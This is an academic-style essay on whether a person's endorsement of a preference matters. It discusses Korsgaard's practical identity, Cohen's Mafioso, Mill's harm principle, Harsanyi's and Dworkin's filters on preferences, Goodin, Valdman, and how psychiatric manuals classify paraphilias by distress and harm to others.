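The categorical imperative leaves open how widely the law applies. An egoist follows a law that covers only her own interests, and even someone who acts on every passing desire is treating those desires as reasons. Korsgaard therefore denies that a person could be a wanton in Frankfurt's sense, although a person could behave like one. The law gets its content from what she calls a practical identity, "a description under which you value yourself" and find your life worth living. Most people have several. The same woman may be a mother, a Catholic, a psychiatrist and a friend, and as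 a psychiatrist she must not pass on what her patients tell her. If she could not do something without losing a fundamental part of her identity, and would rather be dead, then her obligation not to do it is "unconditional and complete". In Korsgaard's later version, from 2009, people also make themselves who they are by acting on their practical identities. As Cummiskey (2011) explains, the psychiatrist affirms her identity as a psychiatrist each time she does what it requires.

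The woman could stop being a psychiatrist or a Catholic, but without some practical identity she would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. She needs such reasons because she is human, a reflective animal that cannot act without them. Korsgaard concludes that if the woman treats any of her identities as a source of reasons, she must also value the humanity that makes her need an identity.

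Korsgaard admits that this does not yet commit the woman to valuing anyone else. The woman could consistently accept that her neighbour's humanity gives the neighbour reasons while denying that it gives the woman herself any. Korsgaard adds an argument based on Wittgenstein's claim that there could not be a language only one person could understand. If someone says "picture a yellow spot", a listener who knows English can hardly help doing it, and a listener who pictures a pink one has made a mistake. Korsgaard thinks reasons are like meanings in this respect, so people can obligate one another directly.

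Both steps are open to doubt. A man who needs a reason to get out of bed may wish he didn't need one, and it isn't obvious that he must value his humanity merely because he can't act without it. The comparison with language shows that other people must be able to understand his reasons, but they can do that without sharing them.

Velleman sees a problem in the theory's foundations, because if a decision is what makes a consideration a reason, that consideration cannot have guided the decision. People do sometimes reason this way. Someone tempted to drink too much may look for anything unusual about the occasion, even that it is Tuesday, and resolve to indulge himself only on such days. He has adopted a general rule, but he chose it because it lets him drink. Velleman calls willing one's own laws in this way "an empty exercise in self-congratulation", although he thinks the difficulty is worse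 for Kant's theory of practical reason than for Kant's ethics. In *A Law of One's Own*, O'Shea similarly objects that Korsgaard cannot justify the standards people use to choose between their identities, and that her account therefore ends in arbitrariness.

### Cohen's Mafioso

G. A. Cohen, who commented on Korsgaard's lectures, challenged her account of identity with the example of an idealised Mafioso, quoted in John Hare's *Korsgaard, Creating the Kingdom of Ends* (2000). The Mafioso has to do "some hideous thing" and is tempted to run away. He "steels himself" because otherwise he would risk losing his identity. Korsgaard describes obligation in the same terms. If endorsing an identity creates obligations, the Mafioso seems to have an obligation to do the hideous thing.

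Korsgaard accepts that the Mafioso's obligation is real, "not just psychologically but normatively", because endorsement is what makes an obligation binding. But she thinks he has a deeper obligation to give up his role. Reflection has rules, and perhaps the most important is to keep going until no further question remains, which would have led the Mafioso to morality if he had followed it.

Hare finds the first part of this reply unacceptable. He describes a heroin addict who feels, while immersed in her life on the drug, that she might as well be dead without it, but who cries out against it at other times. Her feeling that her identity is at stake shows how much power the drug has over her, not that it has any authority. Korsgaard can agree, since the addict rejects that life when she steps back from it. But Korsgaard cannot say the same of a Nazi who has reflected on killing Jews and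 endorsed it. Hare refuses to say that such a man has acquired any obligation to kill.

So the reply depends mostly on its second part. Mitchell-Yellin (2016) defends this part in *Deep Reflection*, arguing that Korsgaard's critics overlook how much immoral action results from inadequate reflection. Bagnoli (2009) argues in *The Mafioso Case* that proper reflection requires relating to other people as equals, which immoralists cannot do. But a Mafioso who thinks that outsiders are not his equals can ask why this is a condition on reflecting well and not simply part of the morality he rejects. Velleman's objection to Brandt applies here too. If good reflection includes treating others as equals, it is no surprise that everyone who reflects well ends up doing so. Korsgaard could defend the condition by appealing to her argument that reasons cannot be private, but then the case against the Mafioso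 is only as strong as that argument.

Even a Mafioso who came to value humanity might not have to leave the Mafia. In a note to the lectures, Korsgaard says that the laws of morality do not abolish the laws of a person's other identities, and do not always override them. Cohen thought that nothing in the idea of a practical identity gives principles priority over loyalty to particular people or groups. His own identity included being Jewish and a fellow of an Oxford college. Downing, in *A Sellarsian 'Self' & Kantian Sources of Obligations*, quotes him calling the claim that wrongdoing usually threatens a person's identity "a huge exaggeration", because a man who gives nothing to the starving may just think "how typical of me, to be so bloody selfish".

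Korsgaard allowed for lapses. Stanford University's *Reflective deliberation* quotes her remark that "You can stop being yourself for a bit and still get back home", which fits a teacher who misses one class but not Cohen's selfish man, who has not stopped being himself at all. Korsgaard could reply that he disowns his selfishness when he reflects, and that he fails the self he values. That is a reasonable answer for the selfish man, but it does not work for the Mafioso, who disowns nothing when he reflects.

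The coherent anorexic tests Korsgaard's theory differently, because she endangers only herself and the argument about other people's reasons does not apply. The question is whether valuing her own humanity requires her to stay alive. She would rather be dead than stop being thin, which is how Korsgaard describes someone with an unconditional obligation. Korsgaard could reply that by starving herself the woman destroys, and so fails to value, the capacity from which all her reasons come. But a Jehovah's Witness who dies after refusing a transfusion also loses that capacity, as does a soldier who dies to save his friends. To condemn only the anorexic, Korsgaard would have to show that some identities are worth dying for and the anorexic's is not, and it is hard to see how that could follow merely from the fact that people need reasons to act.

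## Should an endorsed preference count when it harms other people?

Unlike the coherent anorexic, Cohen's Mafioso endorses harming other people. The same problem would arise on a smaller scale with a head chef who presses a hot spoon against an apprentice's arm whenever she makes a mistake. He enjoys her fear, thinks strong people are entitled to such pleasures, and has calmly defended that opinion for thirty years. His cruelty is ego-syntonic, because it fits his self-image, and he also endorses it on reflection. It would pass Frankfurt's test, Watson's and probably Pugh's. But the apprentice has as much reason to want him stopped as she would if he were ashamed of himself.

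Endorsement matters when people harm themselves because the person who accepts the harm also suffers it. A contented smoker who knows the risks has, in effect, consented to them. The chef can't consent on the apprentice's behalf. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life, but if she refuses one for her small child, a court will usually authorise it. Her faith may be equally sincere in both cases, but in the second the child is the one who would die.

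A person's consent can excuse harm done to them. A boxer agrees to let his opponent hit him, and a patient agrees to let a surgeon cut her open. The patient's consent would excuse the surgeon even if the surgeon hated operating and wished for another career. So when one person harms another, the victim's attitude matters more than the other person's.

### Mill's harm principle

John Stuart Mill gave this contrast its best-known form in *On Liberty* (1859). Under his harm principle, society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. Mill left people free to do what affects only themselves, or affects others only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". But he thought consent had limits, and denied that anyone could validly sell himself into slavery.

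The judge James Fitzjames Stephen objected that everything people do affects somebody. Patricia's parents, for instance, suffered terribly because she would not eat. Mill's answer is that an action loses protection only if it damages certain interests of other people that ought to count as rights. Parents have no right that their adult daughter spare them grief, but an apprentice has a right not to be burned. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the principle depend on a theory of rights, so it can't be applied just by looking for harm.

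The harm principle applies whether or not a person endorses the preference. It protects a passing whim as firmly as a lifelong commitment, and it allows the police to stop the chef even if he has examined his motives and stands by them.

### Harsanyi's two filters

Mill's principle limits what society may do to people. Utilitarians also have to decide which preferences to count when working out what would be best overall. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi proposed filtering preferences twice.

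Harsanyi's first filter is a form of idealised endorsement. It replaces the "manifest" preferences people show in their behaviour with the "true" preferences they would have if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. He thought that only a person's own true preferences could determine what is good for them.

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi applied this to addiction. If an addict carefully considers the facts and decides that he would be better off without the drug, that is his real preference, even if he keeps giving in. If he decides after equally careful thought that he would be better off continuing, Harsanyi accepted that preference too. He excluded only preferences that are not genuine, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands or a taste someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable.

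The second filter excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even when they are a person's true preferences. Suppose ten cooks would each gain two units of satisfaction from watching the chef humiliate an apprentice, who would lose 15. If all satisfaction counts, the humiliation produces a net gain of five units. The filter excludes the cooks' malicious satisfaction, so only the apprentice's loss counts, no matter how many cooks enjoy the humiliation or how carefully they have thought about it.

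Harsanyi argued that malicious preferences should not count, because utilitarians care about satisfying other people's preferences out of goodwill and sympathy, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of malice. The malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality has "no claim for a hearing".

Riley (2008) reports in *The Interpretation of Maximizing Utilitarianism* that R. M. Hare was reluctant to take this step, and argues that utilitarians can't take it consistently if they regard all satisfactions as the same in kind. Harsanyi's appeal to sympathy only partly answers this objection. Someone with enough sympathy might feel for a frustrated sadist and still protect the victim because she would suffer more. Saying that the sadist's pleasure counts for nothing requires a further moral judgement.

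The second filter also tests for malice, which is different from harm. A shopkeeper who wants to expand may ruin a competitor without wishing him ill, and Harsanyi would count her ambition and weigh it against the competitor's loss. He would not count a man's secret pleasure at his rival's leaking roof, even though that pleasure harms nobody.

### Ronald Dworkin on other people's business

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who proposed procedural independence) distinguished personal preferences from external ones. The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference* defines a personal preference as one about what I do or get, and an external preference as one about what other people do or get. Ronald Dworkin argued that a utilitarian calculation should ignore external preferences, because including them would be a kind of double counting. If two brothers both want to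 be rich, each wish should count. But if the elder's wish that the younger be poor also counted, the elder would have a say in his brother's share as well as his own.

The argument is open to question, since counting everything the elder brother wants still counts him as one person. According to Valdman's *Respecting Persons, Respecting Preferences* (2007), Ronald Dworkin himself backed away from the argument in his reply to the legal philosopher Herbert Hart.

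The filter also excludes kind wishes for other people. Michael Winger, a lawyer, objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books that arguments for welfare programmes, or any form of charity, must depend on external preferences. Ronald Dworkin could answer that poor people's own wish for food is personal and counts in full. But the filter would still exclude a voter's wish that strangers have enough to eat, as it would a wish that they starve.

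Many harmful preferences are personal, however. A farmer who wants to divert a river to his own fields may have no opinion about the village downstream. Other preferences mix personal and external elements. A bigot's wish to live in an all-white street is about his own surroundings, but he has it only because of what he thinks of people who aren't white. Ronald Dworkin recognised that nobody could separate the two elements in such a case. He also thought it futile to tell legislators to ignore external preferences, since voters would replace any who did. He therefore relied on individual rights, which forbid decisions that prejudice is likely to have produced.

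These rights don't depend on endorsement either. In *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, Ronald Dworkin (1981) distinguished two arguments against censorship. The first is that suppressing pornography would have worse consequences in the long run. The second is that censorship violates people's rights even if the community would be better off without pornography. On the second argument, a reader who is embarrassed by his taste has the same right as one who is proud of it.

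### Goodin's case for laundering

Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, thinks rights come too late. They filter outputs, blocking certain decisions after everyone's preferences have been counted. If officials measure how much the cooks would enjoy the apprentice's humiliation and then forbid it because she has a right, they have already insulted her by treating her humiliation as potentially worthwhile. Goodin wants to filter the inputs, so that officials never count the cooks' enjoyment.

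The economist Felix Bierbrauer illustrates the problem with a cake that Harry Potter has to share with his envious schoolmate Draco. If Draco's envy counted in dividing the cake, he would get the bigger piece as a reward for being envious.

Goodin hopes to justify laundering a person's preferences by appealing to that person's own preferences, and one of his reasons is a version of the endorsement test. When someone wishes he did not have a preference, officials can ignore it and count the preferences he wishes he had. This excludes a man's prejudice if he is ashamed of it, but it does not exclude the chef's cruelty, because the chef is proud of it.

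For people like the chef, Goodin needs other arguments. One is that people might agree to give up their designs on each other if everyone else does too. That would persuade someone who fears becoming a victim, but not a majority with nothing to fear. Goodin concedes that the majority will never need some minorities' forbearance, and that only moral principles can explain why it tolerates rules protecting those minorities.

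Goodin argues that a sadist's own preferences imply a preference for public policy that respects other people's dignity. A sadist gets more satisfaction from kicking a man than from kicking a dog because people recognise that a man has greater dignity. If public policy denied that dignity, the sadist would lose what he enjoys.

This argument is ingenious, but it proves less than Goodin needs. A thief also depends on other people respecting property, because otherwise he couldn't keep what he steals, but he still wants an exception for himself. Likewise, the chef can want society to respect apprentices in general and still burn his own. Goodin allows that officials may eventually have to rely on ideals that don't come from anyone's preferences. When someone wholeheartedly endorses cruelty, officials probably have to rely on those ideals from the start.

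### Valdman on autonomous but immoral preferences

Valdman gives endorsement, or something close to it, a much larger role. He argues that the state must respect its citizens as persons, which includes helping them satisfy their autonomous preferences. In his view, whatever makes a preference autonomous also makes it worthy of respect. He rejects Ronald Dworkin's view that only preferences about one's own goods and opportunities should count.

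Valdman compares two imaginary people. Mary's wish to be a painter has an ordinary history, fits her character and is supported by good reasons. Jim prefers detective novels to biographies, but his preference has the wrong kind of origin and doesn't fit the rest of his character. Neither preference has any particular moral importance, and Valdman invites readers who value painting more highly to imagine that Mary and Jim want the same thing. If the state still seems to have more reason to help Mary, the explanation must be that her preference is her own. He does not base the state's obligation to help her on how much better off she would be.

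The comparison makes it plausible that autonomy gives others *some* reason to respect a preference, but it is less convincing as an argument that nothing else does. FF's doctors had good reason to stop force-feeding her even though nobody thought her refusal was autonomous. Valdman could say that they were responding to her suffering rather than to her preference as such, but that distinction may not matter to a patient who is begging people to stop.

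The chef's preference seems to be autonomous too. Valdman considers such immoral preferences and maintains that the state has quite a strong obligation to help people satisfy their autonomous preferences. But he calls this obligation prima facie, so other obligations can outweigh it. The state could then have some obligation to help the chef, but its obligation to protect the apprentice would outweigh it.

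Harsanyi would say that the chef's wish never gave him a claim. Both views protect the apprentice, but they differ about whether the chef is owed anything afterwards. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend because he has to take a stranger to hospital does the right thing but still owes the friend an apology. It would be absurd for the state to apologise to the chef. Valdman could reply that the state might help the chef find a harmless outlet, perhaps playing villains in an amateur theatre. That would be sensible if he just liked to feel powerful, but he wants to frighten people who have not agreed to it, and there is no harmless way to give him that. Harsanyi's answer is more convincing here. The chef may have a claim to other things as a person, but his endorsement gives nobody a reason to help him hurt someone.

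### Respecting a preference without acting on it

People disagree partly because they use "respect" to mean different things. Respecting a preference can mean helping to satisfy it, not interfering with it, or treating the person who has it as someone with a point of view. Valdman defends the first. The physician Michael Barilan is more restrictive, arguing that competent people's immoral choices deserve only non-interference, while lives disposed to autonomy also deserve active support. But even non-interference is too much to offer the chef once he picks up the spoon, though it is the right response to a man who fills his diary with hateful remarks about his neighbours.

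Even the chef can claim the third kind of respect. His employer can dismiss him and a court can punish him, and both can explain why and listen to his answer. But they should not hire Beth's brainwashers to change him in his sleep so that he becomes gentle. If he burns nobody, the law should also leave him free to admire cruelty.

The chef's endorsement may also make him more blameworthy than a man who lashes out under a compulsion he hates. That man might be grateful for treatment that the chef would refuse. Endorsement therefore tends to count against a person who harms someone else, although it tends to be a reason to let people harm themselves.

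### When the patient's attitude stops mattering

Psychiatrists have had to decide how much a patient's attitude matters when they diagnose unusual sexual interests. They call a persistent, intense and atypical pattern of arousal a paraphilia. In the fifth edition of its manual, the American Psychiatric Association classifies a paraphilia as a paraphilic disorder only if it causes the person distress or impairment, or if satisfying it has harmed others or risked harming them. The association holds that a paraphilia does not by itself call for treatment.

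The eleventh edition of the International Classification of Diseases draws similar lines. Its rules for a persistent and intense pattern of arousal work out as follows:

| What the pattern involves | If the person is content | If the person is markedly distressed |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the person, or consenting partners, with no serious danger** | No disorder | Disorder |
| **Only the person, or consenting partners, with a significant risk of injury or death** | Disorder | Disorder |
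| **People who are unwilling or unable to consent, but the person has never acted on it** | No disorder | Disorder |
| **People who are unwilling or unable to consent, and the person has acted on it** | Disorder | Disorder |

In the first and third rows, the diagnosis depends on how the person feels. A man with a harmless fetish has a disorder only if it makes him miserable, and distress that comes merely from other people's rejection, or from fear of it, doesn't count. That exception partly avoids the mistake psychiatrists made with ego-dystonic homosexuality, though some critics think the manuals repeat it by singling out unusual sexual interests.

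In the last row, the person's attitude makes no difference. Someone who exposes himself to strangers and has no regrets meets the criteria as fully as someone who despises himself for it. If the diagnosis required distress, it would exclude the people most at ease with harming others. The previous American manual had already allowed acting on the urges to substitute for distress in several conditions, including exhibitionism.

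In the second row, too, a contented person can have a disorder when nobody else is in danger, which complicates the contrast between harm to oneself and harm to others. But a doctor who regards a dangerous practice as a disorder can still need the patient's agreement before treating it, because a diagnosis is not permission to overrule the person.

The rules also don't imply that a preference belongs to the illness. They cover whether a man has acted on an urge towards people who did not consent, but don't settle whether the urge is part of who he is. Treatment usually doesn't settle this either. Most clinicians think they cannot change what arouses a person, although the evidence for this is limited, so they try to reduce the patient's distress and stop him from harming anyone. Therapists teach patients to recognise what makes them more likely to act, such as stress, and drugs can weaken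 sexual urges without changing what arouses the patient. A patient who hates his urges may ask for this help, while one who endorses them may have to be persuaded or compelled, but both have to leave other people alone.
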